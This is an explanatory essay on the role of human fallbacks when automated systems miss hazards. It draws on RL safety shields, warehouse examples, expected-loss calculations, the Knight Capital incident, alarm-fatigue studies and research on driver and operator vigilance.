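# Human fallback in automated systems: catching hazards before harm or limiting the damage afterwards

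## What can a human fallback do when a safety shield misses a hazard?

A human fallback is a person whom the design of an automated system relies on to act when the automation and its built-in protections are not enough. Examples include the safety driver in a test car, the pilot monitoring an autopilot, the operator in a chemical plant's control room and the supervisor who can halt a fleet of warehouse robots. For systems that learn their behaviour from experience, researchers have developed the *safety shield*, a component that blocks or replaces an action when a formal model shows that the action could violate a safety rule. The shield has a mathematical proof, but the proof applies only to the model, so a designer may still want a person to handle real-world hazards that the model leaves out.

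That person can do several rather different jobs. They may notice the danger and act before anyone comes to harm. Failing that, they may keep the damage small, get the work going again by hand, and find out afterwards what went wrong. The phrase "human oversight" covers all of these, which makes it hard to say what the person is worth: someone may be excellent at restarting a warehouse and nearly useless at spotting trouble in it. (Most field experience with human fallbacks comes from driving, aviation and industry, where the automation has no formal shield. Carrying a finding from there to a shielded agent takes a further step of argument.)

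### What a shield guarantees

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it adjusts its *policy*, the rule that maps observations to actions, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, and some actions do harm. A high reward at the end of training also doesn't prove that the finished policy is safe.

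*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the shield to such agents. Its shield needs a safety rule, written in a logical language that can express "always" and "never", and a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm uses these to set up a game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks the worst response the model allows. It then computes every state from which the system can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. These states form the *winning region*. The shield permits exactly the actions guaranteed to keep the system in that region, either by giving the agent a list of safe actions or by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

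Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and bring a tank at 94 litres to its limit. The shield therefore acts well before anything looks wrong, which is the main advantage of planning with a model over watching for trouble.

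If the supply pressure rose so that 3 litres a second came in, a case the paper does not consider, opening the valve at 93 litres would still be on the list of safe actions. Three seconds later, the 100-litre tank would have to hold 102 litres. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only tanks that fill at 2 litres a second or less.

When the observed environment does something that the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won for the system. In the tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such situations into a single "paradise state". This is reasonable, because nobody can compute a safe action from a model that has turned out to be false, but it means that a shield in its paradise state permits every action. The shield also enters that state only if the departure from the model shows up in the observations, as it may when the tank fills too fast. A crack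 in the stand underneath the tank will not show up in the level readings.

### Three kinds of out-of-model hazard

An *out-of-model hazard* is a danger that the system's model omits, misperceives or describes wrongly, so the system's protections do not respond to it. For example, a hypothetical warehouse robot carries pallets along aisles, and its safety rule forbids it to come within a metre of a person while it is moving. Its model contains a map, the positions and top speeds of people and robots, and the robot's braking distance.

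The model may omit the hazard. Suppose a forklift has bent the foot of a storage rack, and the rack will collapse under the next heavy load. The robot's model represents racks only as walls, so no rule stops the robot from setting an 800-kilogram pallet on this one.

A shield can also miss a hazard that its model represents if the robot misperceives it. For example, the vision software might label someone in a silver cold-store jacket, crouching to pick up a dropped scanner, as a shrink-wrapped pallet. The model includes people and the rule protects them, but the shield receives the wrong input.

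A shield can also fail when the robot detects the hazard correctly but the model of the robot's behaviour is wrong. For example, if a cleaner has waxed the floor overnight, the robot's braking distance may have tripled. The robot detects a person ahead and the shield makes it brake at the distance calculated from the model, but it slides into them.

Researchers have made real progress on cases where a shield's model describes the environment's behaviour wrongly. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shields typically presuppose knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, "a requirement that is seldom met in practice". Their shield uses sampled data to build a set of plausible probabilities for each action, and permits only policies that remain safe under the worst of them. It guarantees, with a chosen level of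 confidence, that the true environment lies within those sets, and if it does, the safety rule holds with at least a chosen probability. In their experiments, shields that relied on a single best estimate could violate safety. The approach would help with the waxed floor, provided that the data came from similar floors.

For misperception Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, do something comparable. They start from a shield that would be right if the agent could see perfectly, and ask how probable it is that this shield would allow the proposed action, given that the agent is unsure what it is looking at. An action $a$ passes only if

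$$\inf_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_s b(s)\,\chi(s,a) \ge \beta .$$

Here $b$ is a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state $s$; $\mathcal{B}$ contains every belief compatible with the observations so far and the estimated error rates of the perception software; $\chi(s,a)$ is 1 if the perfect-sight shield allows $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise; and $\beta$ is the required probability. Suppose the compatible beliefs put the chance that the silver object is a person anywhere between 1 and 4 per cent. In the worst case, driving on is then acceptable with probability 0.96, so the shield allows it if $\beta$ is 0.95 but not if $\beta$ is 0.99. The guarantee holds if the true error rates lie within the estimated intervals. According to Scarbro and Mangal, "deployment shift" can push them outside those intervals, because the same object produces different readings in use from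 those in the data. Poor light in a new building would cause such a shift.

Once engineers add a known weakness to the shield's model, it is no longer an out-of-model hazard, but allowing for it can make the system perform worse. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on shielding, describes a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. When the robot's information about the child's position is delayed, the shield keeps the robot farther from the child. With a three-step delay, a shield that gave the robot a list of safe actions intervened about 182 times in a 2,000-step game, up from 117 with no delay, and the robot's average score fell from 50 to 30.

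These methods don't address the bent rack because they all begin from a given set of states that doesn't include rack damage. Staying within the conditions that the designers approved doesn't prevent such gaps either. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, sort the gaps by where they come from, using a traffic-sign detector as the example. A Chinese sign lies outside the intended domain of a car developed for Europe. The other two gaps occur inside that domain. The training images may hardly cover a rare European sign, and the software may fail to learn another sign because of how its developers tuned the training.

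### From the hazard to its cause

What a person can still do depends on when they act. The table follows the bent rack through an invented afternoon.

| Moment | In the warehouse | What a person can do from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard arises | 14:00: a forklift clips the rack | Nothing yet, unless the forklift driver reports it |
| First usable sign | 14:20: a shelf visibly sags | Detection before harm |
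| Last moment to prevent harm | 14:31: the robot is about to let go of the pallet | The chance of detection before harm ends |
| Harm begins | 14:32: the rack collapses and stock hits a worker | Damage limitation |
| Harm stops | 14:40: colleagues have halted the other robots and pulled the worker clear | Manual recovery |
| Operation restored | 17:00: staff move the urgent orders with hand trucks | Post-incident diagnosis, if it has not begun |
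| Cause found | Thursday: an engineer traces the collapse to the forklift | Removing the cause |

*Detection before harm* means noticing the hazard and acting early enough to prevent any harm. Acting at 14:33 is too late. *Damage limitation* means reducing the loss after harm has begun or can no longer be avoided, so strictly it starts in the minute after 14:31, when someone might still shout a warning. *Manual recovery* means returning the system to a stable or working state without the failed automation. *Post-incident diagnosis* means finding out why the failure happened so that somebody can remove the cause.

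The eleven minutes from 14:20 to 14:31 are a generous *time budget*, which is the time between the first usable sign and the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. On the waxed floor, the first sign is the skid itself, and by then that last moment has passed, so the budget is zero or less however vigilant the person watching the robot is. The budget also depends on the observer, because a sign is only usable to someone who can read it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people supervising a robot as it explored an area, novices relied on obvious signs such as the robot stopping or making no progress. A robot moving smoothly towards a damaged rack gives no such sign.

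The later moments can change places. Engineers may find the cause before they dare restart anything, or staff may restart and never find it.

The same intervention can prevent harm or limit it, depending on when it happens. Pressing the stop button at 14:25 prevents the accident, while pressing it at 14:33 keeps a second robot out of the debris. If an incident log records both as "operator intervened", it leaves out what matters most, which is whether the operator prevented the accident. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots that learn from their own operation: a late intervention may rescue the object the robot is handling without preventing a dangerous contact. It also warns that a single intervention can be counted simultaneously as safety, training data and evidence of autonomy. It recommends recording these roles separately,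 along with what triggered the intervention, who had the authority to respond and how quickly the supervisor could act.

### How the person comes into it

The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) divides intervention methods for robots by who decides when a person should step in. In *human-gated* intervention, a person watches and takes over when they see fit, while in *robot-gated* intervention, software decides when to call the person. The distinction predates these terms. Alshiekh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a human teacher gives advice either when the learner considers it necessary or when the teacher does.

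A safety argument needs to distinguish two kinds of robot-gated intervention, because they demand very different things of the person. In the first, the robot sends a question. For example, it stops in front of the silver object and transmits a picture, and the supervisor has to decide whether it shows a pallet or a colleague. In the second, the robot raises an alarm and hands over control, and the person has to understand the whole situation and steer, possibly at once. Including human-gated intervention, there are three routes: noticing the hazard unprompted, answering a question from the machine, and taking over after an alarm.

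The trigger that decides when to question or alert a human is also software, and it can be wrong. Some triggers can respond to hazards outside the shield's model. *No Free Checker* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that requests help when the current state is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail, with a limit on how often it may ask. Checking for unfamiliar states covers more than a list of forbidden states does, and it might detect the crouching figure in silver, but it would not detect the bent foot of a rack outside the camera's view. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports a trigger based on the agent's own uncertainty that failed to predict a safety violation at one step and asked for help at another when the agent was behaving correctly.

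When no trigger fires there is a *silent failure*, one that the automation does not announce, and the only way left to prevent harm is for a person to notice unprompted. This falls very unevenly on the four roles. Detection before harm often depends on that unprompted glance. The later roles mostly don't, because a collapsing rack is its own alarm. (Mostly: a slow gas leak or a steady trickle of wrong deliveries can do harm for weeks before anyone knows that there is something to limit.)

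### Graceful degradation, and who deserves the credit

A system *degrades gracefully* if it loses function in controlled steps, with the remaining functions kept safe, instead of failing all at once. Satellites are a good example. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe the "safe modes" into which a satellite falls back when something fails on board while it is out of contact with the ground: it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands. No person takes part until the commands arrive. Hawkins and colleagues want designers of other autonomous systems to define similar behaviour for the time a system spends outside the conditions it was designed for. They call this a minimum risk strategy. It may be as simple as going back, as when a submersible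 that has sunk too deep rises again. (Coming to a halt is another common choice, though a halted machine can itself be a hazard.)

When a shield's assumptions fail, software can also revise its specification without anyone rewriting it by hand. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high but stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then set off an explosion. The shield's model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined. In the paper's system, a separate checker compares events with the model's assumptions. When it finds a violation, the software pauses the agent and looks for a new specification that fits what has happened. It weakens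 the assumptions first, and gives up part of the safety and performance goals only if no controller could otherwise meet them.

When a system comes through a failure with little damage, the person on duty may have had nothing to do with it. Suppose a warehouse robot loses a sensor, slows to a crawl, parks at the side of the aisle and tells the other robots to take another route. An hour later, a technician pushes it to the workshop. The automation prevented a collision before the technician arrived. The technician reopened the aisle sooner, and the way to measure that contribution is to compare the outcome with what the same automation would have achieved with nobody there. Robot training has the reverse problem, because a robot can get credit for a success that depended on a person. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes TORL-VLA, a training method that prevents a success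 achieved after a human intervention from counting in favour of what the robot did before it. Assessments of a human fallback should likewise avoid crediting the person with what the automation achieved on its own.

In the mine, a person may still be able to make a judgment that the software cannot. If one goal has to be given up, someone should judge whether a flooded mine is better than an exploded one, and the two logical rules do not compare those consequences.

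Automatic degradation works only if the system detects that it is in trouble. Hawkins and colleagues devote a whole activity of their guidance to this, and their examples show how difficult it can be. A farm robot may be allowed to work in rain but not in snow. If the rain turns to sleet, the robot cannot tell at what point it has left its permitted conditions. The bent rack is even harder to detect because nothing that the robot measures changes.

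### Rely on the person early, or late?

Two views of the human fallback follow from this, and both have good reasons behind them.

One view values the human fallback for their judgment in novel situations. A warehouse worker is not limited to what the robot's model covers. They know that racks can fall and that a sagging shelf is a bad sign, so they can act even if nobody foresaw the case. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* says that removing such people leaves unfamiliar failures "without a reliable response". Early intervention can also prevent anyone from being hurt, which later intervention cannot.

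The other view is that people are poor monitors, and that designers should rely on them mainly after the system has reached a safer state. Hawkins and colleagues give most of the reasons, although they include handing control to a person among the possible minimum risk strategies. Watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, and people do it badly. Taking over is also slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of around 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car. Operators who rarely take over lose the skill, and then need it in the hardest conditions. Operators who don't understand what a machine is doing may also override it when it is behaving safely. And constant monitoring takes so much labour that it limits how many machines anyone can run.

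Each view is weak where the other is strong. The first needs the worker to keep watching, for months, robots that do nothing wrong, because their broad knowledge of the world is no use if they are looking at something else at 14:25. The second needs something to bring the system to its safer state before the person arrives. That is reasonable for hazards the automation recognises, but for the bent rack it means waiting for the collapse unless somebody happens to look up. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often people notice the sagging shelf without a prompt, and whether they manage to do anything about it before the robot lets go of the pallet.

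## When is it worth more to catch a hazard than to limit the damage?

Some of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Suppose that the automation has missed a hazard. Let $L$ be the loss if nobody acts, and let $d$ be the chance that the person prevents the harm altogether. Let $q$ be the share of the loss that later action averts, on average, when prevention has failed. With probability $d$ there is no loss, and with probability $1-d$ the loss is $L(1-q)$, so the expected loss is

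$$L(1-d)(1-q).$$

If $L=100$ units, $d=0.2$ and $q=0.45$, the person prevents 20 out of 100 such hazards. The other 80 each cause 55 units of damage, so the average over all 100 is 44 units. These numbers are invented, as are all others in this section that have no source.

If training raises detection, $d$, by ten points to 0.3, the expected loss falls by 5.5 units to 38.5. If it instead raises damage limitation, $q$, by ten points to 0.55, the loss falls by 8 units to 36. Improving damage limitation saves more, even though detection was the weaker role and seemed to have more room to improve.

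Raising $d$ by a small amount $\delta$ saves $\delta L(1-q)$, while raising $q$ by the same amount saves $\delta L(1-d)$. The second saving is larger exactly when $q$ is larger than $d$, so the same improvement saves more in the role that is already stronger. Better damage limitation helps whenever detection fails, which in the example is four times out of five, while better detection saves only the losses that damage limitation would not have prevented.

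Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), use a formula of the same form for much larger disasters. They multiply the chances that a threat gets past prevention, then past the response to it, then past humanity's ability to survive what is left. Each chance assumes that the layer before it has failed. They advise comparing relative changes by asking which factor one can halve the most times. In the warehouse, halving $1-d$ requires the person to prevent 60 hazards in 100 instead of 20. Halving $1-q$ has the same effect but takes a smaller step, raising $q$ from 0.45 to 0.725.

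### What the improvements cost

Equal gains in $d$ and $q$ rarely cost the same. Suppose ten points of $d$ cost £20,000, perhaps for better lighting and sight lines, and ten points of $q$ cost £40,000 for a trained rescue team on every shift. A budget of £40,000 then buys either twenty points of $d$, which cuts the expected loss to 33, or ten points of $q$, which cuts it to 36, so detection is now the better buy. The money should go to detection if a point of $q$ costs more than $(1-d)/(1-q)$ times as much as a point of $d$, which here is about 1.45 times.

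If each further point cost the same, putting the whole budget into one role would be best, because two factors with a fixed sum have the smallest product when they are as unequal as possible. But the hundredth hour of training usually achieves less than the first. Given such diminishing returns, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should be spread across all the layers, whereas a small one may run out before it is worth spending on any layer but the best. They acknowledge that they ignore interactions between layers, an omission that matters more for a human fallback because the same person may be in charge of two layers.

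### Measuring q where detection has failed

By definition, $q$ covers only hazards that the person did not prevent. A drill that begins with "the rack has just collapsed, go" instead measures how well a randomly chosen, fully alerted person responds.

Suppose that the supervisor is attentive on half of the shifts. On those shifts, they prevent 40 per cent of hazards and avert 70 per cent of the loss from the rest. On the other shifts they are distracted, prevent no hazards and avert only 30 per cent of the loss. Averaged over all shifts, $d$ is 0.2 and the supervisor's skill at limiting damage is 0.5, which would give an expected loss of 40. The true figure is 44, because five of every eight missed hazards fall on the distracted shifts, so $q$, the average over missed hazards alone, is 0.45 rather than 0.5.

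Aviation offers some evidence that people who have missed a problem may need someone else to notice it. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed reports of incidents that had not become accidents. Pilots had trouble noticing when they had left out a required action or formed a wrong intention, and in most such cases air traffic control had to step in. Slips, in which a pilot has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, seldom appeared in the reports, apparently because pilots corrected them before anything worth reporting happened. The parallel is loose because these were the pilots' own errors, not hazards that a machine had missed. The findings are still a reason to have a second person for recovery who does not share the first person's mistaken picture of the situation.

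The reason a supervisor misses a hazard also matters. A supervisor can miss the waxed floor while paying attention, and may then respond quickly to the collision.

Detection and damage limitation can also fail together for organisational reasons. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker whose trading system had no formal shield, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a faulty software installation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what happened. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The eighth still held an old function that, since a change in 2005, no longer registered when an order had been filled. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that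 named the order system and an error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the server began sending orders for the same customers repeatedly, and 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

The response also went badly. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and staff looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too. Their main monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits the firm had set, and lagged when trading was heavy, so a more attentive employee would have had the same poor information. Poor monitoring and missing procedures thus lowered both $d$ and $q$.

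An estimate of $d$ should start from what people look at on an ordinary morning, not from the almost hour and a half that the staff had to read the e-mails. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), quoting the safety researcher Dekker, warns against judging people by facts that came together only afterwards. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and according to the SEC its staff did not generally review them. The 97 e-mails are therefore good evidence that a better alert was possible, but poor evidence that the staff were likely to notice.

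### How the harm grows

Some harm is immediate and irreversible, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian at speed, a press closes on a hand or an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file. Then $q$ is near zero however good the response is, and the expected loss is close to $L(1-d)$. With $d=0.2$ that is 80 units, and only prevention can reduce it. For a large asteroid strike, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see little use in paying for a response between the impact and the global catastrophe, and would spend on deflection and food supplies instead. A machine's designer can also lower $L$ in advance, for example by making a robot move more slowly so that it hits less hard even when nobody is watching it.

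Other harm accumulates over time. If it builds up steadily and would reach 100 units after an hour, containing it after 33 minutes leaves a loss of 55 units, so $q$ is 0.45. Raising $q$ by ten points requires containing the harm six minutes sooner. If the harm instead doubles every ten minutes and reaches the same 100 units after an hour, containment after 33 minutes leaves only about 15 units, and after 27 minutes about 10. Acting six minutes sooner therefore cuts the remaining loss by a third, compared with less than a fifth in the steady case. When harm doubles at this rate, a team that arrives ten minutes late faces twice the damage.

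For harm that spreads like this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting the damage early, responding quickly once it is detected, and making sure that the disaster cannot disable the response plan. They warn, for example, against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. The time to containment includes the time it takes to notice the damage, so someone who spots a slow gas leak on its second day still raises $q$, even though they did not prevent the harm.

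Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it grew steadily, which is only a rough assumption, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, and staff could have done that without knowing the cause. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Most physical accidents cause some harm immediately and more afterwards. When the rack falls on the worker, the fracture happens at once, but the bleeding continues until someone stops it. If the impact causes 60 of the 100 units of harm, $q$ cannot exceed 0.4, however good the rescue is.

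| Shape of harm | Where it occurs | What later action can save |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and irreversible | A car hitting a pedestrian; a press closing on a hand; deletion of the only copy of a file | Almost nothing |
| A first blow, then more | A collapsing rack; an explosion followed by a fire | At most the part that follows the first blow |
| Steady accumulation | Faulty trading or payment software; wrongly addressed parcels; a slow leak | More, the sooner someone contains it |
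| Self-spreading | Fire; a computer worm | Most of the loss if the response is early, little if it is late |

Harm can also grow sharply in a single step, for example when an operator sends a faulty software update to a thousand robots at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this leverage. It leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step prevents a great deal of harm, so a person who tries the update on ten robots first may be worth more than a large rescue team.

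One system can appear in several rows. The rack collapse injures someone and also halts deliveries, and $q$ is low for the injury but high for the deliveries. Combining both harms into a single $L$ requires an exchange rate between injuries and lost hours, which many people would refuse to set. It is often better to calculate each separately. The result may be that the warehouse should rely on prevention for injuries and on recovery for deliveries.

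### Hazards that recur

The calculation so far covers a single hazard. If the warehouse expects ten similar hazards at 44 units each, the total is 440. An investigation that leads to a fix removing half of them saves 220. Over the same ten hazards, ten extra points of $q$ would save 80, and ten extra points of $d$ would save 55.

The saving of 220 is a best case because it assumes that the fix is in place before the first of the ten hazards arrives. If four arrive while engineers are still looking for the cause, the fix can remove only half of the remaining six, and the saving drops to 132. If the investigation also has only an even chance of finding the cause, the expected saving halves to 66. Diagnosis doesn't help anyone hurt in the first accident. It also saves less when the other roles are strong. With $q$ at 0.55, each hazard causes harm of 36 and the full saving is 180.

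Much depends on which hazards count as similar. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using weekend test data when the market opened on Monday. According to the SEC, Knight restricted the system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of test data to a list. It did not examine whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from any system, whatever the cause. A repair that narrow covers perhaps one of ten future hazards, which would save 44 units in the invented example. A general limit on outgoing orders might have covered several, including the one that led to the later loss, which was about sixty times as large as the first.

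### False alarms

A designer who wants a higher $d$ will probably install an alarm. Suppose that one operation in 10,000 involves a hazard, that the alarm sounds for 80 per cent of hazards, and that it also sounds for 1 per cent of safe operations. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.0001\times 0.8}{0.0001\times 0.8+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 0.008.$$

In a million operations there are 100 hazards. The alarm catches 80 of them and also gives 9,999 false alarms, so about 0.8 per cent of alarms are real, or one in 126. Catching all 100 hazards would raise that share only to about 1 per cent, because safe operations vastly outnumber hazards and produce all the false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real while the alarm still catches 80 hazards, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.008 per cent.

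In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba argue that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen.

Suppose a stop always prevents the harm, and a real hazard that nobody stops causes a loss of 55 units even after damage limitation. A supervisor who stops the robots at every alarm makes about 125 needless stops for each real hazard, so this is worthwhile only if each needless stop loses less than 0.44 units. If each loses one unit, stopping at every alarm loses 125 units to save 55, and on these numbers the supervisor is right to ignore the alarm. But if the supervisor responds to only one alarm in ten, chosen at random, the alarm prevents just 8 per cent of hazards.

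Nurses in one children's hospital responded more slowly to alarms when the patient's monitor had recently produced many needless ones. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses there for 210 hours. Only 1.0 per cent of the alarms about a patient's condition called for any action on the general ward, compared with 12.9 per cent in intensive care. They also measured how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms. In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes if the patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes if it had produced 80 or more. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.

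The pattern is less clear in the raw ward figures, where the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30. But the slow responses were slower in the group with the most needless alarms, where a quarter took longer than 57 minutes. The sample was also too small to adjust for workload, so some of these nurses may have been slow because they were busy. PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a later study by Bonafide's group, which again found that under 1 per cent of alarms needed action. The mean response time was more than ten minutes.

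Many of the needless ward alarms were correct readings that required no action from the nurse. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, make a similar distinction for cars between random alarms that make no sense to the driver and alarms for situations that the software classifies as dangerous but the driver does not. Either kind can lead people to wait before responding. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 result from Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

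A supervisor can check a camera before stopping anything. If each check takes thirty seconds, finding one real hazard among 126 alarms takes about an hour, which one person could manage in a warehouse with 10,000 operations a day. Each check also uses up thirty seconds of the time available to act, which is acceptable with the rack's eleven minutes but impossible for a driver with two seconds. Sounding the alarm earlier would give the driver more time, but Jones notes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that more of the early alerts turn out to be unnecessary and drivers trust the system less.

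Requiring two detectors to agree would help more. If two detectors of the same quality made independent errors, 39 per cent of their joint alarms would be real, although the pair would catch only 64 hazards in 100. But two programs that use the same camera will seldom make independent errors.

Damage limitation mostly avoids this difficulty, because the accident itself alerts people that they need to respond. A designer comparing detection with a better rescue should therefore count the needless stops and the hours of checking against detection.

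## Do people notice hazards that the automation has missed?

The detection rate of 0.2 in the warehouse calculations was invented, and measured rates vary too much for any single figure to replace it. They depend on what people are watching, how long they have been watching it and what else they have to do. When no alarm sounds, a supervisor has to look in the right place, understand what they see, realise that the machine won't deal with it, and then act. A failure at any of these steps leads to the same accident, but the remedies differ. For example, a camera that tracks a driver's eyes can catch someone looking at a phone, but not someone who is looking at the hazard and waiting for the car to brake.

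### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, radar operators on long watches missed echoes, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps. Now and then it took a double step, and they had to press a key. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour than during it. Researchers have since found similar declines in people who monitor computer networks for intruders, semi-automated trains and industrial processes.

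Lisanne Bainbridge applied this to automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the automation, which even a well-motivated person can't do properly for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens. She also expected operators to lose the manual skill they would need to take over. And if a computer makes decisions faster than the operator can, or uses more information, the operator can't check those decisions as they are made. This last problem is less serious for many out-of-model hazards, because nobody has to recalculate a robot's route to see that a shelf is sagging.

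Mackworth's participants were looking for a faint signal and had no automation to rely on. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, came closer to real supervision. In a simplified flight simulation, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target centred, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervised software that watched four gauges. A gauge's pointer drifted off centre sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually the software caught the fault, lit a red lamp and corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, it failed silently, leaving a green "OK" light on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

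For some participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The people with changeable software soon caught many more of the faults that the software missed. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80 per cent of them, while the people with constant software still caught few. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The people who had used constant software then improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others.

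People with the constant 14-out-of-16 software did no worse than people with the constant 9-out-of-16 software, so this experiment doesn't quite support the common claim that the better the automation, the worse people monitor it. Their monitoring depended on whether the reliability changed. But even the better software missed one fault in eight, far too many for an autopilot, and the researchers suspected that complacency could still be a problem with automation that worked at least 99 per cent of the time. They had also told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel as well as supervise the software, so someone who neglected the gauges was still following part of the instructions.

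In a follow-up study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people over four half-hour sessions. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were again substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose software varied in reliability. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant. So the participants who missed failures were able to see them, but their attention was on the joystick and the fuel, where there was always something to do.

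This seems to contradict Mackworth, whose participants also had only one task and got worse at it. A likely explanation is that the signals differed. In the 1992 version of the gauge task, a pointer stayed off centre for ten seconds and the software missed at least two faults every ten minutes, so anyone who looked regularly had plenty to find. A warehouse supervisor, however, may go months without seeing a damaged rack. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't overcome the problem.

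### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

Gauge-monitoring tasks mostly test whether people look, but a series of Swedish driving experiments separated looking from what happens afterwards. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues put 106 drivers on a test track in a car that appeared to drive itself very reliably but needed supervision. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reanalysed the behaviour of 76 of these drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

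Each of the 76 drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo as it followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. After half an hour, the car in front suddenly left the lane and revealed either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car, stationary about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. A very alert driver could have seen the obstacle earlier, from the top of a rise about 11 seconds before the Volvo would reach it, but the leading car soon hid it again.

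The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits, given objects in the lane as an example, and instructed them to supervise continuously. Sixty of the 76 drivers had also received classroom training, and those who looked away too often or for too long got reminders on the dashboard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* reports that 21 of the 76 still crashed with their eyes on the obstacle.

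In Pipkorn and colleagues' summary of what the drivers said afterwards, 95 per cent of those who crashed had expected the automation to act, and 77 per cent either hadn't realised that they needed to do anything or had realised it too late. At least 72 per cent therefore gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, because a driver who is sure that the car will brake can see the bag clearly and still see no need to act.

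The timing of the drivers' movements supports this explanation. Drivers who faced the inflatable car showed surprise earlier than those who faced the bag, but they didn't start to steer any earlier. Some drivers hit the obstacle without ever putting their hands on the wheel, and requiring people to keep their hands there made no difference to how they responded. Not looking played a part earlier in the drive. A related analysis found that 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. But they were looking at the obstacle in the last seconds.

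Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. This finding is easy to overstate, because the researchers asked about trust after the event. Drivers who had just hit a bag may have remembered their earlier confidence differently from those who had just swerved round it.

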